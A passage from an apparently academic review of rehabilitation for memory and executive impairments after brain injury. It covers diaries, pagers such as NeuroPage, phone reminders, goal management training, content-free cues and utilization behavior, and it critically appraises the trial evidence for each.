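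Two years later he entered a rehabilitation program. He recalled 7 of 50 details from a story immediately and none after a delay. He also had some difficulty with planning and with copying shapes. He lost track of the instructions while doing one test.

For a month V.J.A. attended every day from eight to five. He had 12 individual sessions of an hour each and took part in group activities such as cooking and woodwork. Staff had him use a calendar each day after breakfast, drew up a weekly table of activities and encouraged him to use an appointment book. They tried to prevent errors and gradually withdrew their hints. Two months later he came back for two weeks to go over it all again.

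V.J.A. improved slightly at retaining information that staff repeated often, but he still needed constant monitoring. His wife, whom Sousa calls the main part of the rehabilitation, had to remind him to carry out the activities until repetition had made them familiar. She also made sure he used his calendar and appointment book.

Like J.C., V.J.A. remembered nothing after a delay, so that score does not explain why J.C. succeeded and V.J.A. did not. V.J.A. was 37 years older than J.C. was when he was injured, and he had problems with planning. He also had about six weeks of training, while the 19-year-old had six months and J.C. had years to develop his system. Sousa did not repeat the memory tests afterwards and acknowledges that the follow-up was too limited. V.J.A. might have become more independent with more time, so his case is poor evidence that notebooks cannot work for people like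 him. It does show that a relative can end up doing much of the work.

### Remembering to look

John Mills, another man with severe amnesia, needs constant supervision. His wife Jackie told The Independent that they had tried notes, but "writing things down doesn't work if you don't remember that you have a notebook." They also tried taking photographs of what he did during the day, but he remembered little from them.

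Training can help people remember to check a memory aid, though it doesn't work for everyone. Fish and colleagues describe a study by Camp and colleagues in which 23 people with Alzheimer's disease had a daily task written on a wall calendar. In weekly sessions, a trainer repeatedly asked how they would remember the task, waiting longer before asking again each time they gave the right answer, "by checking the calendar". Within three to seven sessions, 20 of them could reliably give this answer, but only 15 of those 20 were successfully using the calendar.

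Checking can become a habit if it always follows some other event, as V.J.A.'s calendar check followed breakfast. But one check a day is not enough for every intention. A patient who reads at eight in the morning that he has a dentist appointment at three has to remember it for seven hours, and he will probably forget it soon after reading it. More frequent checks would shorten the wait, but he would have to remember each of them. To avoid this problem, Kime, Lamb and Wilson taught a young woman who had become densely amnesic after prolonged seizures to check her diary whenever her watch chimed, which it did every hour.

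## Alarms and pagers that deliver the reminder

An alarm goes off whatever the person is doing, but a diary entry has no effect until someone opens the diary. Baldwin and Powell (2014), in *Google Calendar*, call paper aids passive reminders for this reason. The young woman whose watch chimed every hour used both kinds of aid, since the chime prompted her to read the plans in her datebook.

### The woman with the hourly chime

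In *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, Kime, Lamb and Wilson describe a 24-year-old woman whom they followed for more than a year after she finished treatment. She was in a road accident in May 1991, and her seizures began in the hospital three months later. When she entered a day program in January 1993, she needed help choosing her clothes and someone to make sure she took her medication, and after two weeks there she still could not find the toilet.

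Her datebook had a page for each day, with space for appointments, notes and a summary. Other sections held the therapists' names, the purpose of each session, maps of the hospital and her apartment complex, and instructions for the watch. At each chime she had to open the datebook and see whether anything was due.

She resisted the chime at first, and carrying the datebook in public embarrassed her. The therapists prompted her to use both, and gave her messages to deliver to other therapists so that she had a reason to write things down. In the first 21 days, she checked the datebook after 47.6% of the chimes, even with a lot of prompting from staff and family. After 64 days in the program, she checked it after every chime for a full week on her own. She was still doing so 4, 7 and 13 months after leaving. The later figures depend on her own records, because staff and her mother confirmed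 the checks only for about the first month.

Her scores on standard memory tests hardly changed, but she had learned a procedure. The staff also gave her a prospective memory test that allows people to take notes. The first time, she took none and scored 40%. By the time she left the program, she started writing notes without a prompt, checked them often and scored 90%. She did not remember having taken the test before.

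The chime probably helped because it was always the same. Amnesic patients rarely act on a new instruction they receive only once, but this woman could practice one response to one sound many times a day. The content of the reminder could change every hour without her having to learn anything new.

A monthly calendar is a useful comparison because no alarm prompted her to look at it. She began using it in her last two months in the program, for tasks such as paying insurance and checking the smoke detector. After she left, she used it less and less, then stopped for several months, while her datebook checks stayed at 100%. About six months after leaving, she started using the calendar again without any intervention from staff or family, and her use increased over time, which Kime and colleagues had not expected. She had practiced with the calendar for a much shorter time than with the datebook,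 so the missing alarm may not be the only reason she stopped using it.

She had also complained that her life felt like a dream. The feeling faded, which she attributed partly to having "pictures, a journal, and a datebook to look back at," though she was also having psychotherapy for it. The program also included home visits, written instructions for most multi-step tasks and training for her family, so her progress cannot show how much the watch alone contributed.

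### How NeuroPage works

Even if the woman checks her datebook every hour, she has to remember any instruction that falls due between checks. If it says to leave for the dentist at 2:15, she reads this at two o'clock and has to remember it for 15 minutes. A pager avoids this by delivering the instruction when it is due.

The best-studied system of this kind is NeuroPage. An engineer in California, whose son had had a head injury, developed it with a neuropsychologist. The pager's wearer chooses what to be reminded of and when, for example to take a tablet at six every evening. Someone else enters the messages into a computer, so the wearer has no device to program and very little to learn. At six the computer sends the message, the pager beeps or vibrates, and the wearer reads the message and takes the tablet.

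The system takes over two of the five steps from intention to action: storing the intention and recalling it at the right moment. Hersh and Treadgold (1994) argued that it works as a prosthetic, more than an ordinary compensatory device. The wearer still has to start and finish the action, and an amnesic person who delays may forget the message.

With a pager, someone still has to pass the details of a new plan to the people who enter the messages. *A generic, 'in-house', alphanumeric paging system for prospective activity impairments* (Kirsch, Shenton and Rowan, 2004) describes using a pager to remind a man with a brain injury to write information from therapy in his daily planner, so that he could discuss it with a relative in the evening. He used the planner reliably while the messages were coming.

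Repeated doses are another risk, since the six o'clock message arrives whether or not the wearer has already taken the tablet. One newer phone system asks the user to answer each reminder by recording whether they took the medicine, and a relative can see the answers. Relatives who discussed it in *The iMHere 2.0 System for Family Caregivers of Older Adults* thought this could prevent second doses, including one whose sister sometimes forgot that she had taken a pill. The discussion did not test whether the feature works.

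Aldrich claims in *Pager messages as self-reminders* that conventional aids offer little to people with memory impairments because using them requires fairly normal memory. J.C.'s case shows that this claim is too strong, though he had ten years to build his system. A pager requires much less of the person on the first day.

### The trials of 1997 and 2001

In *Evaluation of NeuroPage*, Wilson, Evans and colleagues (1997) tested the pager with 15 people in a single-case ABA design. Some had memory impairments, and others had trouble planning and organizing after frontal lobe damage. Each person carried out significantly more of their chosen tasks with the pager than before it.

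A randomized trial published in 2001 included 143 people aged 8 to 83. After two weeks of monitoring without a pager, one group received pagers for seven weeks while the other waited. The groups then swapped. More than 80% of those who completed the 16-week trial did significantly better with the pager at everyday tasks such as washing, taking medication and keeping appointments.

*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gives the results for the 63 participants with traumatic brain injuries. The table shows the share of their chosen tasks that they carried out.

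| Group | Before any pager | After the first 7 weeks | After the second 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47% | 72% (with pager) | 67% (pager returned) |
| Waiting list first | 48% | 49% (still waiting) | 74% (with pager) |

The waiting group barely changed until it received pagers, so recovery and the extra attention from researchers are unlikely to explain the improvement. But even with pagers, both groups missed more than a quarter of their tasks.

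Many participants in these trials had problems other than memory loss, although the trials are often cited as evidence about memory. To join the larger trial, a person needed to have difficulty with at least one of memory, planning, attention or organization. A few participants had learning difficulties dating from childhood. The average result therefore doesn't show how much a pager would help a person with amnesia as severe as K.C.'s. It is also weak evidence about dementia, because few participants had it, according to *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia*.

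Baldwin and Powell count eight studies of NeuroPage, all favorable, but the studies are not fully independent. Barbara Wilson is an author of all eight, and at least two are further analyses of people from the 2001 trial.

The results were good enough for a British health authority to set up a nationwide commercial service. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2003) describe its first 40 clients, who were aged 14 to 81 and most often had a head injury. A follow-up about ten years later looked at another 40 users, 17 of whom chose to get the messages on their own mobile phones. The most common message was still a reminder to take medication, though some people also used the service to help manage their moods.

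### What happened after people returned the pagers

People in the first group still carried out 67% of their tasks seven weeks after returning the pager, compared with 47% at the start. If the pager had only substituted for their memory, the rate should have fallen back to about 47%.

In *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning*, Fish, Manly and colleagues (2008) compared the head-injury participants with 36 stroke patients from the same trial. The pager helped both groups while they had it. Afterwards, the head-injury group kept its gains on average, but the stroke group returned to its original level.

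The stroke group was older, had been injured more recently and had poorer executive function, and any of these differences might explain the result. A comparison within the head-injury group is more informative. People with poorer executive function were less likely to keep their gains, even after the researchers allowed for the demographic differences between the groups.

Fish and colleagues suggest that executive problems may affect whether using a pager temporarily is enough to establish a lasting routine. Suppose a message to take a tablet arrives at six every evening for seven weeks, just as the news begins. The person may come to associate the news with the tablet, and the news can then be the cue when the messages stop. But they have to notice this cue unprompted, stop what they are doing and start the task, all of which people with executive problems find difficult.

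The explanation is plausible, but a count of completed tasks can't show what prompted the person to do them. A spouse who had watched the messages arrive for seven weeks might have started giving the reminders. The checks also came only seven weeks after people returned the pagers, too soon to tell whether a routine will last for years.

A routine can replace the pager only for things that happen regularly, such as taking a tablet every evening. Since people with amnesia can learn habits through practice, some might manage their daily tasks without the pager after using it for a few months. They would still need a reminder for anything new, such as a dentist appointment.

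### Phone calendars

An ordinary phone can do most of what NeuroPage does, with no rental fee and without marking its owner as a patient. The second advantage mattered to J.A., the 43-year-old man in Baldwin and Powell's study. He had severe memory problems and poor executive function after an assault, and he had missed important medical appointments. He refused to use a diary, a wall calendar or sticky notes because he thought people would look down on him, but he accepted text messages from Google Calendar on the phone he had owned for years.

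J.A. chose when the messages would come and could have up to five for each event, from ten the night before to five minutes beforehand. His partner kept a record of what he forgot during the six weeks before the messages began and, after a week of practice, during six weeks with them. The researchers compared each of the first six weeks with each of the second six, a total of 36 pairs. In 90% of the pairs, he forgot a smaller share of his appointments, rehabilitation sessions and mosque visits in the later week. Baldwin and Powell call this a 90% improvement, but it does not mean that he forgot 90% less.

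In the fourth week with the messages, J.A. misplaced his phone and missed a third of his events. After he found it, he forgot nothing for the rest of the study. Baldwin and Powell had chosen not to withdraw the messages, partly for ethical reasons, so this accident is the closest the study came to testing what would happen without them. It suggests that he depended on the messages from week to week, though one bad week could have other causes.

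J.A. also had help keeping the calendar up to date. He learned to add events himself in eight weeks of lessons, but the researcher entered them all during the six weeks that counted toward the results. His partner told the researcher what was coming up, and J.A. received a daily text asking about new events. The study therefore shows that he could respond to reminders, but not that he could maintain the calendar alone.

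McDonald and colleagues compared Google Calendar with a paper diary in 2011. Twelve people with brain injuries tried both, in random order. Both helped, but the calendar helped more, and participants said its timed text messages were the most useful feature. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* (Zemsky and Gillen, 2025), a review of aids for people who have had strokes, reports success rates of 82% of tasks with Google Calendar and 55% with a standard diary. The comparison is small, but because both aids can store the same appointment, it supports the idea that the interruption itself helps.

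A person may have to learn each device separately. R.R., a woman with a moderate to severe memory impairment, learned to use a smartphone calendar and was still using it with similar success 18 months later. When she tried a different smartphone without training, she completed fewer tasks. Someone who has mastered reminders on a phone may therefore need training to use a smartwatch or voice assistant, even though it can deliver the same reminders.

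### Larger trials and null results

*AppReminders*, a pilot trial of a reminder app for people with brain injuries, cites a meta-analysis of prompting devices by Jamieson and colleagues. People with memory difficulties did better with these devices than with usual care or a paper diary, by 1.27 standard deviations. In most fields, a difference of 0.8 counts as large. But the calculation included only 147 people, about as many as the 2001 pager trial.

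In people with multiple sclerosis, reminders helped on some measures but not others. Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis*, sent 38 people reminders by phone in one period and texts with news or sports in another. The news texts were a good control because people's phones interrupted them in both periods. With the reminders, people were less distressed and forgot 9% of the items in their daily diaries, compared with 31% with the other texts. Their scores on a questionnaire about everyday memory did not differ between the two periods. The questionnaire may cover problems that timed messages can't help with, such as losing track of a conversation.

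In July 2026, Ghani, Thant and colleagues published the largest of these trials, *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”*. It followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden, whose average age was about 75. Half received a tablet with an app that gave reminders about medication and medical appointments and also included games and photographs. The rest received usual care. The trial lasted 18 months, far longer than the NeuroPage trials.

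The app had no clear effect on whether people took their medication, which nurses checked by counting leftover pills for two regular medicines. After 18 months, 47% of the app group and 39% of the others were taking both roughly as prescribed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 12 months the app group had done slightly worse. The two groups were also equally good at everyday tasks such as shopping and managing money.

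The app group reported a better quality of life, by 0.75 points on a scale from 13 to 52. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the analysis the researchers originally planned found no significant difference. About 40% of participants dropped out.

Low use may be part of the explanation. Half of the app users with usage records opened it 125 times or fewer in the first year, or at most about once every three days. People who used it more reported a better quality of life than the comparison group, but those who keep opening an app may differ in other ways from those who stop. The participants also had much milder memory problems than J.A. or Kime's patient, and people miss tablets for reasons other than forgetting, such as side effects.

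Hackett, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*, had more success in a laboratory. Ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia completed more tasks with a phone reminder than without one, and spent less effort on checking. Those who checked more completed more tasks when they didn't have the app, but checking made no clear difference when they did, as one would expect if the reminder had replaced checking.

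The results depend largely on what researchers measured. Reminders have clear effects on whether people do the particular task they were reminded about, but small or no effects on general questionnaires and on daily functioning over many months. Ghani and colleagues' pill counts are an exception to this pattern, because the app's reminders were about medication. They are the best reason to doubt that the gains in short trials will last when people have to keep using the technology at home.

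### Reminders that people receive but do not act on

Stapleton and colleagues used an ABAB design to test text reminders with five people who had traumatic brain injuries. The reminders helped the two people with mild to moderate memory problems but not the other three, who had more severe memory problems and executive difficulties.

J.A. had the same combination of problems and did well. Baldwin and Powell suggest that the repeated messages may have made the difference, because he would have had to ignore as many as five to miss an event. He had also chosen events that mattered to him. Both explanations concern how to get someone to respond to a reminder rather than how to deliver it on time.

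## Patients who remember the goal and do not act on it

The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal lobe damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. Alan Baddeley described another patient, who was given some string and a pair of scissors and asked not to cut anything yet. He began cutting at once. When someone pointed out the mistake, he said he knew he was not supposed to cut the string, but he kept cutting. Both patients could state their instructions, so a reminder would have given them no new information.

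### Goal neglect

Lapses like these had been hard to study because they turned up only occasionally. Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, describe a task that produces them much more often. A screen shows 13 pairs of letters or numbers, one pair every 0.4 seconds, with the two items side by side. The person watches either the left or the right side and reads out any letters that appear there. After the tenth pair, a sign flashes in the middle to show which side to watch for the remaining pairs, plus for right or minus for left. On half the trials, the person has to switch sides.

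Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials. All 15 could state the rule correctly before they started and afterwards. Two pieces of paper on the table also showed which sign went with which side. Of seven patients whose head injuries had mainly damaged the frontal lobes, five failed.

These failures are not explained by an inability to follow the rule. Seven of the 15 healthy adults began following it after the experimenters asked them to repeat it and, in some cases, also asked them after every trial which sign they had seen. All 41 people in another group, aged 60 to 70, succeeded once the experimenter started pointing out each mistake. After getting it right once, people rarely went back to ignoring the sign.

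Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, called this failure to act on a remembered goal "goal neglect". The person feels as though the requirement has slipped their mind. The researchers found goal neglect extremely common after frontal damage when a task was new, had several requirements at once and gave little feedback on errors.

An experiment by Duncan and Baddeley suggests why the number of requirements matters. They asked people doing the letter task to also press a key whenever a dot appeared. In the first block of trials, people who heard about the dots before the letters missed an average of 3.2 dots, while those who heard about them after all the letter rules missed 6.6. Only 38 people took part, and Duncan and Baddeley say the result needs replication.

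Their work is also a reason to be careful about describing frontal patients as intellectually intact. They tested three patients with major frontal damage who had IQs between 126 and 130 on a standard scale but scored 30 points lower on average on a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Healthy people who do badly on that test are also more likely to ignore the plus or minus sign. In a later review, Duncan concludes that this kind of problem-solving ability accounts for some but not all of the executive deficits that follow frontal damage.

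### The Six Elements and Hotel tests

In the letter task, a sign appears on the screen, but the tests in Shallice and Burgess (1991), *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave patients no cue for when to change what they were doing. In the Six Elements test, patients had to divide a fixed time between six simple tasks. In the other test, they ran errands, such as buying a brown loaf, in a street near a London hospital and had to follow rules such as spending as little money as possible.

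Three patients with head injuries affecting the front of the brain had severe difficulty with both. They typically spent too long on one task. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two did well on other tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could not bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay unless something in the situation signaled it. V.B. seems to have had the same difficulty with his four small jobs, when he would have had to turn his head to see the clock.

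The Hotel Test is a later variation. The person has 15 minutes to work on each of five simple tasks, such as sorting coins. Each task would take more than 15 minutes to finish, so the best plan is to spend about three minutes on each. Healthy people almost always get to all five. Someone can sort coins well and still fail the test by never moving on to the other tasks.

### R.P. and her pager

R.P. had been a school science technician before an artery in her brain burst when she was 42. Surgeons clipped two aneurysms five days later, but within a day her brain's arteries went into spasm. The loss of blood flow damaged both frontal lobes, the right more than the left. For three weeks she was awake but hardly moved or spoke, and she stayed in a rehabilitation unit for nine months.

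Years later, without help, she often failed to take her medication, wash clothes or water the plants. Researchers gave her a NeuroPage pager, took it away and gave it back. *External cueing systems in the rehabilitation of executive impairments of action* reports that the pager effectively prompted her to act at the right time.

R.P. already knew what she had to do. The pager signalled when to do it and interrupted whatever she was doing. The 1998 paper attributes the pager's success to a combination of external control and more sustained attention to her own actions.

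She also had trouble stopping. Fish, Manly and Wilson (2007), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient*, report that she washed 33 parts of her body in a fixed order in the bath, lost her place and started over. A paper checklist with only eight parts shortened her baths. The 1998 paper suggests that the checklist helped her foresee and recognize the consequences of what she was doing, which made her more likely to change it.

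### R.P. ten years later

R.P. used the pager for about five years. She and her husband, J.P., then replaced it with an electronic organizer that she could program herself, hoping it would make her more independent. It helped for a while, but she used it less and less and eventually stopped.

When Fish and colleagues assessed her ten years after the first study, the couple estimated that she took five hours to get ready in the morning and 90 minutes to get ready for bed. They could rarely leave the house before midday. She spent a long time cleaning her teeth, gathering toiletries and washing her glasses, and she drifted between tasks without finishing them. J.P. said that she would stop if he asked her to, but "as soon as my back's turned, she'll start again." She knew she should take her medication and do the chores, and wanted to, but did not do so reliably.

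Her test scores had hardly changed in ten years, so a decline in her abilities is unlikely to have caused the relapse. Her memory was still average. She stated the aim of the Hotel Test correctly before and after taking it, but she attempted only two of the five tasks, even though the examiner reminded her of the aim halfway through. During the duller tasks she tried to start conversations about other things.

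The couple chose three goals: getting ready in three hours in the morning, getting ready for bed in 30 minutes, and taking medication three times a day without a prompt from J.P. This time the researchers tested the checklist and the pager separately. R.P. had a checklist for two fortnights and later the pager for 17 days, with periods of no aid before and after each. J.P. kept the record. The table compares each aid with the periods without one.

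| Goal | Checklist | Pager |
|---|---|---|
| Morning routine | No reliable change | About 61 minutes shorter |
| Evening routine | About 13 minutes shorter | About 37 minutes shorter |
| Medication | More doses without a prompt | Every dose without a prompt |

She consistently met all three goals with the pager. Saving 61 minutes would not shorten a five-hour morning to three hours, so her mornings without the pager must have been shorter than the couple had estimated.

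The pager came after the checklist because it took longer to obtain, so practice or gradual improvement could have contributed to its results. This is unlikely, because R.P. went straight back to her earlier level during the week after the pager phase. A final phase with both aids cut another 18 minutes from the morning routine but made no clear difference to the other two goals.

The pager messages were also less specific than those of 1998. The psychologist Judi Ellis distinguished "pulses", which are intentions for a particular time, such as watching a program at eight, from "steps", which can be carried out over a longer period, such as phoning the bank sometime today. Healthy people often use diaries for pulses but rarely for steps, perhaps because it is hard to say what should prompt a step. Taking medication was a pulse for R.P., but getting ready faster was a step, for which the pager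 sent messages such as "bath time" that each stood for several activities she already knew.

### Why the pager worked better than the checklist

R.P. filled in the checklist diligently throughout, so she did not simply forget to use it. Both the checklist and the pager reminded her what to do, but she acted on the pager's reminders much more consistently. Fish and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which they call speculative.

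The pager's loud noise can interrupt what someone is doing, unlike a paper checklist. R.P. presumably looked at the checklist when she paused or finished something, but her difficulty was that she did not pause. A list is little help to someone who is still cleaning her teeth and sees no reason to move on. This may also explain why the 1998 checklist worked in the bath, where she kept losing her place in a sequence. Fish and colleagues suggest only that the parts of the bathing routine were easier to constrain.

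J.P. favored the third explanation, that she experienced the messages as coming from someone else. He called the pager a "friendly helper" and thought the organizer had failed because she knew its messages came from herself. She liked to help people, so a message that felt like a request might have been more likely to make her act. But she also had to program the organizer, and the effort of keeping it up to date could explain its failure just as well.

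Her performance on the Hotel Test complicates all three explanations. The examiner was a real person who interrupted her and told her the aim, but she still got to only two tasks. One prompt in 15 minutes may have been too little, or she may have needed a message that named the next thing to do. To settle whether the sender matters, researchers would have to send her the same messages at the same times and vary only their apparent author. Nobody has done this with R.P.

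Six months later she still used the pager but no longer used the checklist. The couple could accept morning invitations at short notice. They had also added a more general message, "stop and think about what you're doing", which arrived twice a day, three days a week. They found it useful, though the researchers did not test its effect.

### Goal Management Training

A pager service cannot predict every time someone will stray from a task, so another approach is to teach people to notice when they do. In *Rehabilitation of executive functioning*, Levine, Robertson and colleagues (2000) give the example of a woman who starts tidying her apartment for visitors, sees a letter she has not answered and spends the next hour writing a reply, so the apartment is still untidy when the visitors are about to arrive.

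Ian Robertson developed Goal Management Training from John Duncan's theory of how frontal damage disorganizes behavior. The training teaches people to stop what they are doing, define the main task, list its steps, learn the steps, and check whether they are doing what they planned. If they are not, they go back to the beginning.

Levine and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people with traumatic brain injuries to an hour of this training or an hour of practice at reading and tracing mirror images. Before and after, the participants did paper tasks that required them to keep several rules in mind, such as circling numbers and underlining fruits in a paragraph, and some of the later tasks were harder. On proofreading, only the mirror group made more errors the second time. The goal management group also made fewer errors on a sorting task that had not been part of the training. The groups did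 not differ in accuracy on the third task. These are modest results from a very short course, and the researchers had not selected people who were disorganized in daily life.

K.F., a 35-year-old woman who had trouble preparing meals after a brain inflammation, received a longer version of the training. She skipped steps, misread recipes and kept rechecking the instructions. She reported difficulty with 8 of 10 recipes before the training, 3 of 10 afterwards and 1 of 10 three months later. For 14 of the 20 meals after training, she used either a recipe checklist or the instruction "stop and think", and she had trouble with one of them. She reported no strategy for the other six and had trouble with three. K.F. decided when to use a strategy, so the comparison may partly reflect which meals she found difficult or how she felt that day.

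K.F.'s success with a checklist contrasts with R.P.'s morning routine. K.F. tended to lose track of a recipe, and a list could help her return to it. She also remembered to tell herself to stop, which many people with executive problems would find difficult because they would be absorbed in something else when the time came.

### Cues without content

A content-free cue, such as a tone or a one-word text message, prompts a person to stop and review their goals but contains no information about what those goals are. If the cue improves performance, the person must already have had the necessary information, and the cue must have helped them use it.

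In *Rehabilitation of executive function*, Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002) gave the Hotel Test to ten people with brain injuries. Without cues, the patients did significantly worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ, and often stayed on one task at the expense of the others. They did better when occasional tones interrupted them as a cue to think about their overall goal. On important measures, their scores then no longer differed significantly from the healthy group's, though with ten patients the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

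The tones carried no information about the tasks, so the patients' earlier difficulty cannot have come mainly from poor memory or misunderstanding the instructions. The test can therefore help a clinician choose what kind of aid to try. A patient who improves with tones probably does not need a notebook for this kind of task.

The Hotel Test requires people to remember the goal for only 15 minutes. Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*, tested the idea in daily life with 20 people who had brain injuries and problems with prospective memory. An earlier summary of the study, *External alerting strategies for the rehabilitation of executive dysfunction* (2006), gives the details. The participants had to phone a voicemail service at four set times each day for ten days. The researchers first taught them the times by errorless learning,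 so that few people would fail because they did not know when to call. The participants were also taught to pause and review their goals in response to the word "STOP!"

On five randomly chosen days, participants received eight texts that read only "STOP!" None arrived within an hour of a scheduled call. Participants made more calls on those days than on other days, and made them closer to the right time.

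The gap of an hour rules out the simplest explanation, that people picked up the phone because it had just buzzed. Someone who read a text at one o'clock still had to remember to call at two. The texts may have led people to think about their calls more often during the day, which would have kept the next call in mind or given them a chance to plan for it.

### The Assisted Intention Monitoring trial

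In *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*, Gracey, Fish and colleagues tested whether the same kind of cue helps people do things they have chosen themselves, rather than a task invented by researchers, such as phoning a voicemail service. They randomized 74 people with brain injuries and problems with everyday organization.

The treatment began with two sessions of shortened Goal Management Training, each lasting one and a half to two hours. Participants then received eight "STOP" texts at random times every working day for three weeks. The comparison group spent sessions of the same length learning about brain injury and playing Tetris, then received eight texts a day asking them to ignore the message. After three weeks the comparison group switched to the treatment, while the original treatment group received nothing further.

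The main outcome was the share of intentions that participants carried out each day. It combined regular tasks they had chosen at the start, one-off tasks that came up later, tasks the study required (such as keeping the phone charged) and calls to an answering machine. The machine recorded the calls, and participants reported whether they had done the other tasks.

The main analysis was per-protocol, so it included only people who had completed the trial as planned. It compared each group's results across the two periods. People achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their intentions during the treatment, or about one more every three days for someone with ten intentions a day. The gain was 7 points for the phone calls and 3 points for everything else. The plausible range for the overall gain was 0.1 to 7.4 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

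An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who drop out. Gracey and colleagues ran this analysis for the first three weeks and found no significant difference between the groups, with an estimate of 1 percentage point and a range of about 10 points on either side. About a fifth of the participants had dropped out, but this is not the only reason for the different result, because even among people who completed the trial, the difference after the first three weeks was only 1.4 points and not significant. The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect in this comparison.

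The comparison across both periods is more sensitive, but the group that had the treatment first did not get dummy texts or Tetris afterwards, so some of the apparent gain could come from the loss of contact with the researchers. Gracey and colleagues cautiously accept that the treatment has some effect. Their conclusion seems fair for the phone calls, where the result agrees with the earlier study and does not rely on self-report. The evidence for other everyday intentions is much weaker.

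The gain is also much smaller than in the 2001 pager trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials measured different tasks in different people. A message that names the task and arrives when it is due leaves the person much less to do than a bare cue does. But a bare cue can also apply to an intention that nobody has told the pager service about.

Other evidence on bare cues is mixed. Gracey and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study in which periodic alerts did not improve performance on a dull attention task, although activity in part of the right frontal lobe fell while people were receiving them. That study's researchers thought people were relying partly on the alerts to keep the goal in mind. In another trial, a full course of Goal Management Training with text reminders improved results on questionnaires and cognitive tests, and the improvements lasted six months,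 but the design could not show how much the texts had contributed.

The AIM trial excluded people whose memory was too poor to retain their intentions or the training, so its results apply to people more like R.P. than J.C. A bare cue such as "STOP" doesn't state the goal, so the reader has to remember it. A person with severe amnesia who agreed at breakfast to phone the bank would have forgotten the plan by lunchtime. A bare cue therefore seems unlikely to help, though none of these studies tested bare cues in people with amnesia that severe.

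The young woman in Kime's study is a partial exception. Her hourly chime carried no more information than a "STOP" text, but it prompted her to check the datebook where her plans were written.

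## Patients whose actions are triggered by nearby objects

R.P. needed a pager to start things she had already decided to do. People with utilization behavior have nearly the opposite problem, because they start using objects within reach without having planned to. Such a patient might put on a pair of spectacles lying in front of him, then put a second pair on over the first. *Sense of agency in health and disease*, a review that gives this example, adds that patients accept such acts without question and offer only superficial explanations when challenged. The French neurologist François Lhermitte named the behavior in 1983.

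### Lhermitte's procedure

Lhermitte left the patient's hands free and showed him an everyday object, such as a glass. He first held it well away from the patient's hands, so that taking it would require a large movement, then brought it within reach of one hand. A patient with utilization behavior took the object and used it. The test rests on the assumption that a healthy person would ask what to do with the object or why the doctor was offering it.

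The patients had damage to the left frontal lobe, the right or both. *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (Lhermitte, 1983) describes five of them as examples. They grasped and used many kinds of objects, whether they saw them, touched them or both. Lhermitte concluded that these patients took the presentation of an object as an order to use it. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews the cases published over the next three decades and finds that patients notice no mismatch between what they do and what they meant to do. When asked about an action, they say they wanted to do it.

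Lhermitte proposed that the parietal lobes, toward the back of the brain, respond to what a person sees and touches, and that the frontal lobes normally inhibit those responses. In his account, frontal damage removes this inhibition, and the person becomes dependent on whatever is in front of them.

### The environmental dependency syndrome

A doctor holding out a glass is an artificial situation, so Lhermitte also observed two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, in more ordinary places. These were a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, a gift shop and an apartment. In *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986), he reports that the patients behaved as though each place contained an order to do whatever people do there. When he described his home to them as a museum, they stared at the furniture and commented on each picture.

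Lhermitte proposed calling this condition environmental dependency syndrome and described it as a disorder of personal autonomy. The two patients did not behave identically, and he thought their personalities influenced how the loss of autonomy appeared. In 1992 Hoffmann and Bill described a case that fits this view, a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes from a disease of the brain's arteries. When they took him into a lecture room that had a board and pens, he began to teach, treating the doctors as his pupils. Another patient, a 65-year-old politician and amateur actor whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest, took on whatever social role suited the setting.

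In the museum scene, unlike with the spectacles, the furniture and pictures were already there, and the patients' behavior depended on what Lhermitte told them about the place. A healthy guest might also play along out of politeness if a host called his home a museum. One neurologist observed two patients and no healthy visitors for comparison, which is not enough to show how unusual the patients' behavior was.

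### Imitation, reflex grasping and anarchic hand

Imitation behavior is copying another person's gestures without being asked to. Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues describe a test for it in *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*. The clinician claps, slaps both thighs or gives a military salute, without giving any instructions. If the patient copies the gesture, the clinician tells them not to and makes the gesture again.

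Lhermitte thought imitation and utilization had a common cause, with utilization as the more advanced stage. If so, patients who show utilization should also imitate. Flanagan and colleagues tested 32 people with the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal lobes and changes personality and social conduct early. Five showed utilization, but two of those five did not imitate, and scores for the two behaviors were unrelated across the whole group. These results don't fit a single progression from imitation to utilization, though five patients are very few.

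Reflex grasping is much simpler than either behavior. Babies close their hand around a finger placed in the palm, and the reflex can return after frontal damage. Some patients then can't let go, while others repeatedly grope toward anything close to the hand in a stereotyped way. *The Representation of Objects in Apraxia* uses the term magnetic apraxia for this compulsive touching and grasping, usually by the hand opposite the damaged side of the brain. Lhermitte regarded utilization behavior as an extension of it. One patient can show both, but in practice they differ in what happens after the hand closes. A reflex can explain why a patient grips a pair of spectacles, but not why he puts them on.

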